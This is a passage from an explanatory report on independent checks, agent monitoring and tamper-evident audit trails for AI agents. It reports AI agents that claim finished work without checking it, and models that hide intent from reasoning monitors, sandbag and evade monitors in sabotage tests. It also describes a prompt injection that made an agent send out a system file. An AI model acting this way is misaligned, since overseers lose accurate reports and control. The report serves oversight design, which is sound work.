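The first term, p², is the probability that both checkers would miss by chance alone. The second comes from scoring each miss as 1 and each catch as 0, which gives each checker's score a variance of p(1 − p). The covariance of the two scores is the probability that both miss minus p², and the correlation r is that covariance divided by the variance. Rearranging gives the probability that both miss as p² + rp(1 − p).

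If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of harmful steps, both miss 1 per cent of them when their misses are uncorrelated (r = 0) and 5.5 per cent when r is 0.5. In the second case, the second checker misses 55 per cent of the harmful steps the first has missed (5.5 divided by 10) and catches only 45 per cent of them, despite catching 90 per cent of harmful steps overall.

| Each checker misses | Both miss, r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 | r = 1 |
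|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 9% | 11.1% | 19.5% | 30% |
| 10% | 1% | 1.9% | 5.5% | 10% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.5% | 1% |

In the earlier example, the clerk missed 30 per cent of the 20 frauds the company faced each month, so six got through. A second clerk with the same miss rate would reduce this to about two if their misses were unrelated, but only to about four if r were 0.5. Correlation matters even more for good checkers. At a miss rate of 1 per cent, a correlation of 0.1 makes joint misses about 11 times as common as they would be if the misses were unrelated.

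Two people's errors can be correlated even if they never communicate. Suppose a fifth of fraudulent invoices are skilful forgeries and the rest are crude. Two clerks in different cities catch all the crude ones, and each misses half of the forgeries at random, so each misses 10 per cent of the frauds overall. Both miss a quarter of the forgeries, or 5 per cent of all the frauds. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss only 1 per cent. The correlation (r) is about 0.44, and it comes entirely from some frauds being harder to spot than others.

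### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago with N-version programming, in which separate programmers write several versions of the same program and the computer uses the result most of them agree on. A simpler arrangement uses two versions and treats any disagreement as a warning. In a Swedish railway system, for example, signals turned red if the two programs gave different results. Both arrangements depend on the versions failing on different inputs.

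Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested that assumption. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the same specification for a small anti-missile program, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked separately and were told not to discuss the project. They wrote 27 programs, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine. After each program had passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

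Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 per cent of the inputs. But on 1,255 inputs more than one program failed, whereas unrelated failures at the same rates would have produced about 126 such cases. On two of those inputs, eight programs failed.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of them. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one shared failure, and the correlation between the two programs' failures was about 0.59. The two programs may have given different wrong answers, so comparing their outputs might still have revealed a problem. Many other pairs shared no failures, but nobody could have known in advance which ones.

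About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four of the students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in pure mathematics but can fail in borderline cases on a computer with limited precision. More than one student, when testing whether three points lay on a straight line, allowed for an angle of zero but forgot 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder than others and lead different people into the same mistakes, just as a skilful forgery can fool both clerks. They did not blame the specification. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

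The experiment covered one problem, and the longest program had only 1,004 lines. Knight and Leveson concluded that a system of several versions might be less reliable than calculations that assume independence predict. They did not claim that the result would extend to other software, or that N-version programming was useless. Supporters of the method attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it.

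Measuring r directly is difficult when failures are rare. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify the assumption of independence for extremely reliable software. The invoice company would have the same difficulty on a smaller scale. If two clerks each missed 1 per cent of frauds and their misses were unrelated, they would both miss the same fraud once in 10,000 frauds. At one fraud per working day, they would do so about once every 40 years. Planting fake frauds would speed up the measurement, but only to the extent that they resembled real ones.

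### AI models that make the same mistakes

Cost was long a major obstacle to N-version programming, since three versions cost about three times as much as one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people have begun experimenting with many implementations of a single specification. The same fall in cost makes it more attractive to have a second AI model check an agent's work. If the two models come from different companies, their errors might differ.

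Kim, Garg and colleagues tested that expectation in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). They compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions from a Stanford leaderboard, and those of 349 models to 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the model-sharing company Hugging Face. When both models in a pair got a Stanford question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, while random choice among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. On the Hugging Face questions, which usually had ten options, the figures were 42 per cent and 13 per cent.

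The 60 per cent figure is the chance that two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, while r concerns how often both are wrong, so the figure should not go into the formula as r. The distinction matters less at an approval gate, where the only answers are yes and no, because two checkers who wrongly approve a step have given the same wrong answer.

Using models from different suppliers made little difference to how often they shared errors. On the Stanford questions, models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies, after allowing for accuracy. The gap was nearly seven points on the Hugging Face questions. A model by Google and one by the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between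 them. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when their companies and architectures differed.

In the same study, a model grading another model counted a wrong answer as correct if it would have given that answer itself, so it overrated models less accurate than it was. The effect was strongest when the two models shared a provider or architecture. If an agent misread a delivery note, a second model could miss the error even after reading the original note, because it might misread the note the same way.

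In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had nine models judge, without an answer key, the free-text answers of 39 models to difficult questions. The researchers measured similarity by comparing the overlap in two models' answers with the overlap expected from their accuracy alone. (For yes-or-no answers from two checkers with the same miss rate, this score equals r.) Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, and the tendency remained after the researchers controlled for each model's accuracy. For instance, one judge rated a smaller model from its own family as 71 per cent correct and a rival as 67 per cent correct, although the rival scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, 51 per cent to 41.

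Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models of varying ability, pairing each only with models from other developers. The more capable models made more similar mistakes. They warned that as models' mistakes become harder for people to find, people may leave more of the checking to other models, even as those models increasingly make the same mistakes.

Both studies relied mainly on exam questions, and stronger models have since replaced the ones they tested. Models' errors may be less correlated when checking a payment against a delivery note than when answering a hard chemistry question, or more correlated if the note is badly printed. The results also show correlation rather than cause. Still, they are a good reason not to treat a model as independent just because it comes from a different company. A company that plans to use a model as a first reader can give it and the agent the same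 cases with known answers and count the errors they share. Kim and colleagues also recommend calibrating each pairing of model and judge against correct answers.

A person's errors may be more independent of an AI system's than a second model's would be. Kim and colleagues cite work by Wenger and Kenett in which language models' responses to creative tasks resembled one another much more than people's did. Creative tasks are very different from checking invoices, though, and a convincing forgery can fool both people and models.

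### Double-checking in hospitals

Hospitals have long had one person check another's consequential steps. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before a patient receives them. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), in *Independent Double Checks*, calls such a check independent only if the two people work separately and neither knows the other's result. A nurse who holds up a syringe and says, "This is 5 units of insulin, can you check it?" has already suggested the answer. Researchers call this a primed check. Both nurses may have independent evidence because they look directly at the syringe, but the suggestion can still lead the second nurse to repeat the first nurse's error.

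In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020) examined how often nurses check doses independently in practice. Observers on nine wards of a children's hospital watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. A reviewer then compared each dose with the patient's records to find errors, without knowing how the nurses had checked it. Hospital policy required a double-check for 3,563 of the doses. The nurses independently checked 36 of these, or 1 per cent, and did a primed check for 92.5 per cent. For the rest they did an incomplete check or none.

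The required double-checks had no clear benefit. The odds of an error were 11 per cent lower with a double-check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. When nurses chose to double-check a dose that did not require it, the odds were 29 per cent lower. The nurses may have paid more attention to checks they had chosen to make, or the doses they chose may have differed in other ways. Only 36 of the required checks were independent, too few to show whether independence would have helped.

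*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's units, helps to explain why independent checks are so rare. It describes how a rule that two nurses must sign for each medicine led to primed checks, which were a quick way to get the second signature. Nurses were short of time and colleagues, and some saw no point in another full check when a patient had been receiving the same dose for days. A clerk who has paid the same supplier every month for three years may also see little point in checking each payment in full.

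Trials in simulated settings give a better idea of what a second person can add. Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018), in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, found that two nurses caught more planted errors than one, but many still got through. According to the figures in ISMP's guide, detection of a wrong dose rose from 9 to 33 per cent, and of a wrong vial from 54 to 100 per cent. A newer randomised trial, *Is independent double-checking superior to single-checking in medication administration error detection* (2026), tested independent checks specifically. They helped experienced nurses find errors but did not help nurses early in their careers, and they took about five minutes longer for each set of medicines. The paper also warns of social loafing, in which each person makes less effort because someone else is checking too.

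*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2019), a systematic review of 13 studies, found too little evidence that double-checking reduces errors or harm compared with single-checking. Only three of the studies reported whether and how they distinguished independent from primed checks. ISMP is more optimistic and cites studies in which independent checks caught 95 per cent of errors. At that rate, a second check would reduce an error rate of 10 per cent to 0.5 per cent. But the studies ISMP lists include detection rates as low as 15 per cent, so a company could not assume that its checks would catch 95 per cent.

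ISMP also explains why even a properly independent check can fail. If a nurse miscalculates a dose, a colleague is unlikely to make the same mistake. But if two drugs come in nearly identical packages, the packaging that misled the first nurse can also mislead the second. Changing the packaging or scanning a barcode addresses that kind of error. A forged letterhead can mislead two people at the invoice company in the same way, so calling the supplier on a known number does more good than having a second person look at the letterhead.

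### The objection from missing context

A checker who is too separate from the work may not know enough to judge it. Suppose a supplier agrees over the phone to take 20 per cent off an invoice because some boxes arrived damaged, and the agent pays the reduced amount. A checker who has only the order, the delivery note and the bank's record sees an underpayment and blocks a correct payment. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 14 studies, reports the same problem among nurses, who found it harder to double-check medicines correctly when they could not see how the hospital pharmacy had prepared them.

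The objection is a good argument against withholding facts from the checker, but a check can be independent without doing that. The second nurse needs the order, the vial and the syringe, but not the first nurse's conclusion. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the second nurse check the dose against the original order before looking at the first nurse's verification. Similarly, the clerk at the invoice company could work out from the documents how much to pay and to which account, and write down the answer before opening the agent's explanation.

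In the case of the damaged boxes, the clerk's figure would be higher than the agent's, and the agent's explanation would mention the discount. The clerk could then call the supplier to confirm it. The clerk would use the agent's account for context and to know what to ask, but would get the evidence for the discount from the supplier.

A well-chosen question can also provide context without giving away the answer. In one simulation that ISMP cites, nurses checking a colleague's work caught 15 per cent of wrong-patient errors with a checklist that did not mention the patient's identity, and 80 per cent with one that prompted them to verify it. An approval screen could prompt the clerk to enter the account number from the signed contract, instead of showing the agent's number with a button marked "confirm". But a list of questions directs attention to the errors its author thought of.

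A separate check also needs someone available to do it. One neonatal unit in Zhao and colleagues' review retrained its nurses and introduced a standard procedure, but the share of drug calculations that a second nurse checked fell from 79 per cent to 5 per cent, largely because nurses could not find a free colleague. An American children's hospital had more success by building the check into the pause before each procedure and giving staff regular feedback. Two-person checks of infusion pump settings there rose from none to 90 per cent and caught four errors before they reached a patient.

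In the 2026 trial, an independent check of a set of medicines took five minutes longer. If an independent check of a payment also took five minutes longer, the company's 100 consequential steps a day would need more than eight extra hours of work. ISMP advises hospitals to reserve independent checks for the tasks and medicines with the greatest risk of harm, and the company could similarly reserve them for changes of bank details.

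Only the agent can provide some context. If the agent paid one of two duplicate invoices and rejected the other, a clerk can confirm with the bank and the supplier that the company paid the right amount once, but can't independently confirm why the agent made that choice.

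## Where an agent's actions can be observed

Premise 3 is that a complete and trustworthy record of an agent's steps can come from somewhere other than the agent. Completeness comes first, because protecting the record from tampering doesn't help if a payment was never recorded. For the invoice company, a complete record would include all 100 consequential steps a day, whatever route the agents took, with enough detail for the clerk to judge each one.

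### The reference monitor

Computer security experts set a demanding standard for this in the early 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but any user might write a program to read secret files or take over the operating system, the software that runs all the other programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) recommended building such computers around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program against a list of what its user may do. The list can be a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices along the top, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

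The mechanism must be tamper-proof, every access must go through it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Without the size limit, nobody could establish that the mechanism meets the other two conditions.

Anderson explains how a commercial system of the time, Honeywell's GCOS III, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to ask the operating system to read or write files, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off, so some accesses went unchecked. Treating the whole operating system as the monitor would have meant verifying 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. Testers had also broken into the system several times.

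A reference monitor decides whether an access may go ahead, while an observer only has to record it, but the same conditions apply to both. The record will be incomplete if the observer has gaps and unreliable if the agent can edit the observer. If the observer is too large to check, the company may not discover either fault. Hiring testers to look for gaps is not enough because, as Anderson points out, a failed break-in shows only that those testers found no way in.

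The concept also assumes, among other things, that the computer has correctly identified each user. If the invoice agents and the clerk share one login, the supplier database can record every change of bank details without showing which of them made it.

### Five places to record one change

Suppose an invoice agent changes the bank account number on file for a supplier. The company could look for evidence of the change in five places: the agent's own report, the gateway through which the agent calls its tools, the operating system of the agent's machine, the network, and the system that receives the change, which here is the supplier database. If a payment follows, the bank's ledger is also a receiving system.

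| Observation point | Who writes the record | What it captures | What it misses | Access that would let the agent change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's report | The agent | "Supplier confirmed the new details; record updated" | Anything the agent omits or gets wrong | None beyond what it already has |
| Tool gateway | The gateway software | The request to change the account to 9082, and the reply | Changes made by a route that avoids the gateway | Control of the gateway's settings or log |
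| Operating system | A recorder on the agent's machine | Which program contacted the supplier database, and when | Usually the account number; work on other machines | Administrator rights on the machine |
| Network | A separate network device | The two machines' addresses, the time, the amount of data | Encrypted contents; steps within one machine | Control of the network device |
| Supplier database | The database software | Old and new account numbers, the login, the time | The reason; what the agent read elsewhere | Administrator rights over the database |
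| Bank's ledger | The bank | Any payment to the account ending in 9082 | The change itself, if no payment follows | Access to the bank's own systems |

The agent's report is the only one of these records that gives a reason for the change, and the only one whose wording the agent controls. UT Austin's lecture slides *Authorization you build* state that "the agent's own report is not evidence". That is right about reports of success, but an agent's report of a problem is evidence.

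The gateway's record is the easiest for the clerk to use because it contains the supplier's name and the new account number, but some steps may not go through the gateway. An agent that can write and run its own programs might contact the supplier database directly, and the gateway would then record only that the agent ran a program. The UT Austin slides give the example of a program that contacts a university's grading system directly, so the permission rules for the agent's tools never apply. The invoice company can prevent direct access to the supplier database by giving the password to the gateway and not to the agent.

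The operating system can also record the direct connection, because every program on the machine needs the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. But this record is usually too low-level for the clerk. According to the slides, the kernel, the core of the operating system, "cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one", and the same is true of account numbers. The record also covers only that machine, so if the agent hands the job to an outside payment firm's agent, it shows only that the two machines exchanged data.

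A network device is separate from the agent's machine, so an agent with administrator rights on that machine could switch off a recorder there but could not reach the device. But the device provides the least detail, because encryption hides the contents of most messages.

The receiving system records the effect of an action, whichever route the agent took. This record is the best evidence of what happened, but it exists only once the change is complete, so an approval gate has to work from the request. The agent needs permission to write to the supplier database to do its job, and the company must make sure this permission does not extend to the database's change history. The bank's ledger is even safer because nobody at the company can edit it.

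The records from outside the agent do not show whether the supplier asked for the change. The company can establish that only by checking with the supplier.

### Linking system events to their meaning

The operating system comes closest to recording everything on one machine, so making its record readable would be useful. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a "semantic gap" between what an agent is trying to do and the events that a computer records. A log of the agent's tool calls may show that it ran a script successfully, while the operating system's record shows a program writing to a file. Neither record is enough to tell whether the script did what the user wanted.

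AgentSight records an agent's messages and system events from outside the agent's own code, using a Linux feature that runs small, restricted programs inside the kernel. One of these programs copies messages between the agent and its language model just before the machine encrypts them or just after it decrypts them, so the copies are readable. Another records events such as starting a program, opening a file or connecting to a network. A filter discards everything that does not come from the agent or from a program it started, directly or indirectly.

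The software then uses three signals to match the messages with the events:

- Process lineage: the event comes from a program that the agent started, or from one which that program started in turn.
- Timing: the event happens within a short window, 100 to 500 milliseconds, after a response from the model.
- Matching text: a file name, web address or command in the model's response also appears in the event.

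Finally, a second language model reads the combined record and writes an assessment of whether the actions fit the task.

At the invoice company, the model's response might include a command to set the account number to the one ending in 9082. A fifth of a second later, a program that the agent started runs with that number in its command and connects to the supplier database. All three signals link the response to the program, and someone reading the log could see both the stated purpose and the action.

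Zheng and colleagues go too far in claiming that the signals together definitively establish cause and effect. If two invoice agents work on the same machine, an event can follow one agent's message by chance. If an agent edits a script today and a scheduler runs it at the end of the month, the run falls far outside a half-second window. AgentSight also takes the agent's purpose from its messages, so it can show that the agent acted on its stated plan, but not that the plan was based on a correct reading of the delivery note.

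In one test, a hidden instruction on a web page led a coding agent to send out a system file while it was building a program. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model concluded that the actions did not fit the assigned task. In another test, that model identified an agent that kept repeating the same failed web search. The paper gives no miss rate or false-alarm rate, so these tests show that the method can work but not how often it does. AgentSight added an average of 2.9 per cent to the running time of three programming tasks, each run three times with it and three times without.

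AgentSight does fairly well on two of Anderson's conditions and less well on the third. It can follow an agent into programs that a tool gateway would miss. Its main program has only about 6,000 lines of code, though it depends on a kernel thousands of times larger. However, an agent with administrator rights on the machine could stop the recorder, even though Zheng and colleagues describe the boundaries where it collects data as tamper-proof.

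Merging events doesn't make the record short enough for a person to review, either. If each of the 200 daily invoice runs produced as many events as that test, the company would collect 104,200 events a day and still have 7,400 after merging, or 74 for each consequential step on the clerk's list.

### Receipts and who writes them

A receipt is a record of one step that a separate program produces as the step happens. Gupta (2025), in *Verifiability-First Agents*, places a wrapper between the agent and its tools to produce them. When the agent calls a tool, the wrapper computes a hash of the request, a short code that changes if the request changes. It passes the request on, waits for the reply and computes a hash of that too. A separate service then signs the result with its own digital key. Each receipt R therefore has six parts:

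R = ⟨id, tool, args_hash, result_hash, t, σ⟩

These are an identifier, the tool's name, the hashes of the request and the reply, the time and the signature. For the changed bank account, the tool would be the one that updates supplier records, and the request would contain the supplier's number and the new account number.

The receipt is good evidence that the tool received this request and returned this reply. It doesn't prove that the supplier database changed, because a faulty tool can return "OK" after a failed update. The receipts in the UT Austin slides partly address this problem by also including observed effects and the identifiers that outside systems assigned. For example, the clerk can use the bank's reference number to look up a payment at the bank.

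Gupta argues that an agent cannot act undetected, because the signing service rejects any action without a receipt. This is true only of actions that go through the wrapper, so the company still has to block every other way for the agent to act. The system also prompts an agent to explain a suspicious action, then signs and stores the answer. The signature can prove what the agent wrote and when, but not whether the explanation is true.

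Which program writes a log, then, matters as well as what the log contains. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format that would identify the program. It is a single-author draft on the website of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, and is not a standard. The draft distinguishes self-recording, in which the agent writes its own log, from independent recording by a gateway, an external monitor, or a helper program running alongside the agent. It requires an independent recorder to identify itself in every entry and recommends that it sign entries with a key the agent does not have.

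The draft permits agents to record their own actions if no one else has verified their identity, and asks them to declare in the first log entry that they are doing so. It recommends independent recording for agents whose identity has been independently verified, but does not require it. Readers therefore have to check who wrote a log before relying on it.

Even a separate recorder can depend on what the agent reports. One of the draft's examples is an external monitor that "receives action notifications". If the notifications come from the agent, the monitor will miss any step the agent omits and will record any misreported step as the agent described it. According to the draft, an independent recorder has no incentive to leave anything out. But the company that configures the recorder may have one, especially if the missing entries would show that it skipped a review.

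For AI systems that the EU AI Act classes as high-risk, the draft requires a log entry before any step that moves money or changes an outside system, and another should follow afterwards. The earlier entry shows that someone or something authorised the step before it happened, which a log written afterwards cannot do. It also makes missing records easier to notice. If the machine crashes during a payment, a clerk can see an entry with no matching outcome and know to ask the bank what happened.

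The draft's privacy rules, however, make the log less useful for judging a step. The log stores hashes of inputs and outputs instead of the text, so a clerk who opens the entry for the changed bank account sees a 64-character code, not the account number. The company can keep the original in a separate system and link it to the entry. If the company deletes the original, the log still proves that a step took place, but nobody can tell from it whether the step was right.

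### Evidence behind claims of finished work

Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, measured how often coding agents in everyday use claim to have finished when there is no record of a check. The two Intel engineers examined every available transcript of Microsoft's coding agent, VS Code Copilot, on Khan's workstation. The transcripts covered 45 sessions from April to October 2026, in which the agent used tools 20,577 times. Khan and Kumar divided the sessions into 2,336 episodes, each running from one human instruction to the next. The agent changed code in 893 of these.

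Khan then used a set of fixed rules to label an episode unverified if it contained no check after the last change to the code. Compiling, running or testing the program counted as a check, as did opening the resulting web page. Khan inspected samples of 30 episodes at several stages and used the mistakes to improve the rules. Over four versions, the share of unverified episodes fell from 42.1 to 25.1 per cent. Early versions had missed real checks that did not look like conventional tests.

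In the final samples, 25 of 30 "unverified" labels and 29 of 30 "verified" labels were correct. Khan and Kumar used these results to correct the estimate:

0.251 × 0.833 + 0.749 × 0.033 ≈ 0.234

The first product is the share of episodes that the rules correctly labelled unverified, and the second is the share that they wrongly labelled verified. The agent therefore handed back about 23.4 per cent of code changes without a check (95 per cent confidence interval 17.1 to 35.7 per cent). The agent also kept a to-do list. Of the 322 items it marked complete after editing, 186 (57.8 per cent) had no check between the edit and the mark.

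These figures are generous in one respect, because the checks were not independent, as an overseer needs them to be. The agent usually ran them itself, and the evidence came from the coding tool's transcripts. The rules required only that a check had run, so a failed test could count as verification. However, the developer may have tested some of the work by hand, which would not appear in the transcripts. The study covers one developer and one product, and Khan audited rules he had helped write, so it is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

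The study also found that 40 of 3,548 requests to edit a file, or 1.1 per cent, never succeeded. A log that recorded only requests would show 40 changes that did not happen. If the invoice company's 100 consequential steps failed at the same rate, a log of this kind would contain about one false entry a day. The gateway therefore has to record the reply as well as the request, and the receiving system can confirm the outcome.

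Steps that belong together can be hard to connect. Khan and Kumar looked for cases in which one session used a file that another had written. Only 4.5 per cent of these uses came within ten minutes of the file's last change, and the median gap was 8.8 days. A rule that linked sessions only if one started within ten minutes of another's end found six of the 24 connected pairs. The invoice company would need to follow the file, rather than rely on timing, to connect an edited payment script with the wrong payments it makes weeks later.

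A more complete record is also more dangerous to keep. Transcripts from 16 of the 45 sessions contained a total of 1,326 entries that appeared to include passwords or other credentials. Khan and Kumar designed their own log to leave out the content of messages and files, which removed the credentials but also much of what a reviewer would want to read. The invoice company could keep full account numbers in a separate store that only the clerk and investigators can open.

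### The model's written reasoning

Many AI models write out intermediate reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer or act. This text can reveal a plan before the model acts on it. If an invoice agent writes that it can't find the delivery note and will assume that all the boxes arrived, the clerk learns of an assumption that neither the supplier database nor the bank's ledger records.

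OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) found that models that exploited loopholes in coding tasks often stated the plan openly in their reasoning, and that a second model reading it could flag the behaviour. But when OpenAI trained a model to avoid such thoughts, most of the misbehaviour continued and the model hid its intent. OpenAI therefore advised developers against putting strong training pressure directly on the reasoning.

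Written reasoning comes from the system being checked, and it may not describe what led to an action even if an observer preserves every word. A model can do some of its processing without writing it down, and a simple step may need no written reasoning at all. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI acknowledges that monitoring works only while the reasoning remains informative and legible.

That condition became harder to meet in September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card, OpenAI's technical account of the model, called the change a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a forum post, quotes the card's explanation that Astra's reasoning contained less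 incriminating information about its misbehaviour.

OpenAI tested Astra under ordinary conditions and under adversarial ones, in which testers encouraged it to evade monitoring. The decline appeared under ordinary conditions, so this encouragement cannot be its only cause. Under adversarial conditions, Astra could deliberately underperform without being detected and sometimes evaded monitors during sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hid messages in unrelated text, and reported that it was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

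Better behaviour and worse monitorability can offset each other. Suppose the invoice company faces 20 harmful steps a month and its checks miss 30 per cent of them, so six get through. If a new model takes only ten harmful steps but the checks miss 60 per cent, six still get through. In an OpenAI simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. To the extent that the flags depended on Astra's written reasoning, some of the drop could reflect the decline in monitorability, with more misbehaviour being missed.

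The cause of the decline is unclear. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture alarms* (2026) describes the model's looped design, which passes information through the same parts of the model repeatedly, allowing it to do more processing without writing words. The safety experts Fortune interviewed did not necessarily blame this design for Astra's results, but they feared that other companies would copy and extend it until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

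OpenAI concluded that auditors need methods beyond reading a model's reasoning. The clerk can use that reasoning, like an agent's own requests for review, to add steps to the list but should not use it to remove any.

### How much activity an observer covers

An observer records only the activity connected to it. OpenAI runs a monitor over its internal coding agents, and in standard setups the monitor receives the full conversation, including reasoning, tool calls and results. According to IT Brief UK, OpenAI said that less than 0.1 per cent of traffic was outside this coverage, mostly in custom or local setups. When OpenAI released Astra, it said it had also added monitoring for all outside customers' use of the model that involved tools.

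METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, estimated in October 2026 that only about 75 to 94 per cent of OpenAI's internal agent traffic on GPT-5.5 or models at least as powerful was eligible for monitoring, CNA reported. The estimate is for the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding monitoring during the review, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The estimate may also count different traffic from OpenAI's earlier figure, so the two do not necessarily contradict each other. Still, an outsider with access to a company's system can arrive at a much lower figure for coverage than the company itself reports.

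If the invoice company's observers covered 75 to 94 per cent of its consequential steps, six to 25 steps a day would go unrecorded. If one step per working day were fraudulent, and fraud were equally likely everywhere, between one and five frauds a month would leave no entry for the clerk to review. The true number could be higher, because a company is least likely to have installed observers in unusual local setups, where its agents may also behave least predictably.

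The company can measure part of this gap itself by comparing records from different systems. Suppose the bank's ledger shows that the agents made 70 payments in a day, but the gateway recorded only 68. The other two bypassed the gateway, so it covered about 97 per cent of payments. This comparison works because every payment ends up in the ledger. If an agent reads a confidential price list, the company can make a similar comparison only if the system that stores the list also records who opens it.

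## How an audit trail is made tamper-evident

The invoice company can find payments that the gateway missed by comparing the gateway's log with the bank's ledger, but this doesn't show whether anyone has since altered the remaining entries. The second half of premise 3 is that people can still trust a record months later, when a payment is in dispute and someone may have a reason to change the log.

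Ordinary logs of agents' work do not meet this standard. Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), in *NovaFabric*, surveyed the documentation of 11 popular tools for tracing what agents do and found that none offered a cryptographic way to detect later changes to a stored trace. An administrator can edit an entry in the tool's database, and the log will not show that it was changed.

### What an entry has to hold

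Protecting a log is of little use if its entries leave out what a reviewer needs. Suppose that an agent changes a supplier's bank account while the approval gate is out of order, so the change goes through without the clerk. A full entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Entry for the changed bank account |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Invoice 311; the supplier's current record |
| Tool and parameters | Supplier database: set account to 9082 |
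| Result | "Updated"; previous account 4417 |
| Rule | Payment policy, version 12: a clerk must approve |
| Approval | None |
| Identities | Invoice agent 3, for the accounts department; the gateway wrote the entry |
| Versions | Language model, agent software, database tool |
| Time and position | 10:03:05, step 31 of the run |

Bindschaedler and colleagues use a similar list in their Agent Flight Recorder. They also record whether the agent was working on a live system or a test copy, which other agent, if any, handed over the task, and how much authority that agent passed on. They leave out the model's reasoning because it differs between models and raises privacy concerns, and because the model's provider may forbid customers to log it. An investigator would have to look elsewhere for the agent's stated reason for changing the account.

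The approval field needs particular care. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives an invented example of a firm that claims a person approves every external email. The firm's policy requires a separate server to hold a permission, approved by a person, that names the recipient and identifies the exact attachment. The firm's agent sends a file to a press address after a user confirms the message in the agent's chat window, but the server holds no such permission. The email therefore breaks the policy, even though the log contains a confirmation.

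The invoice company has the same reason to tie each approval to an amount and an account number, and to take those details from the payment software. Otherwise the clerk could approve $24,000 for account 4417, and the log could show "approved" beside a payment to account 9082.

A log should also include failed attempts. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), an agent looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log omits that a rule blocked the first version of the email and that a person approved a reworded one. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell whether the email was ordinary work or a way around the rule.

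### Three entries in a chain

The usual protection starts with a hash, which changes if the text changes, as in Gupta's receipts. The most common method, SHA-256, turns a text of any length into 32 bytes, written as 64 characters. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash.

Two copies of an entry produce the same hash only if they match byte for byte. If one program writes an amount as 24000 and another writes it as 24000.0, the hashes differ even though the payment is the same. Designers therefore write every entry in a single standard format before hashing it, so that harmless differences do not look like tampering.

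Storing a hash beside each entry is not enough, because anyone who edits the entry can replace its hash too. A hash chain includes each entry's hash in the next entry:

hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)

Here H is the hash function. Three entries from the packaging invoice might look like this, with invented hashes of four characters:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
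|---:|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent reads invoice 311 for $24,000 | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Agent changes the supplier's account to 9082; approval: none | 7c1e | b350 |
| 3 | Agent pays $24,000 to account 9082 | b350 | 2fd8 |

A month later the supplier complains that no money arrived. A manager who wants to hide the missing approval edits entry 2 to read "approval: clerk". The hash of entry 2 is now e94a, but entry 3 still contains the old hash, b350. Anyone who recomputes the hashes will find the mismatch. Deleting entry 2 would also leave a mismatch, because entry 3 would then follow entry 1, whose hash is 7c1e.

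If the manager controls the whole log, however, they can also replace b350 with e94a in entry 3, which changes the hash of entry 3 to 61c7. No later entry contains the old hash, so the chain is consistent again. In a longer log the manager would have to recompute every later hash, but a computer can do that for 10,000 entries in about a second.

Even a less thorough forger can change the last entry in a chain without detection, because no later entry contains its hash. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000. Checking the chain revealed the changes at every position except the final entry.

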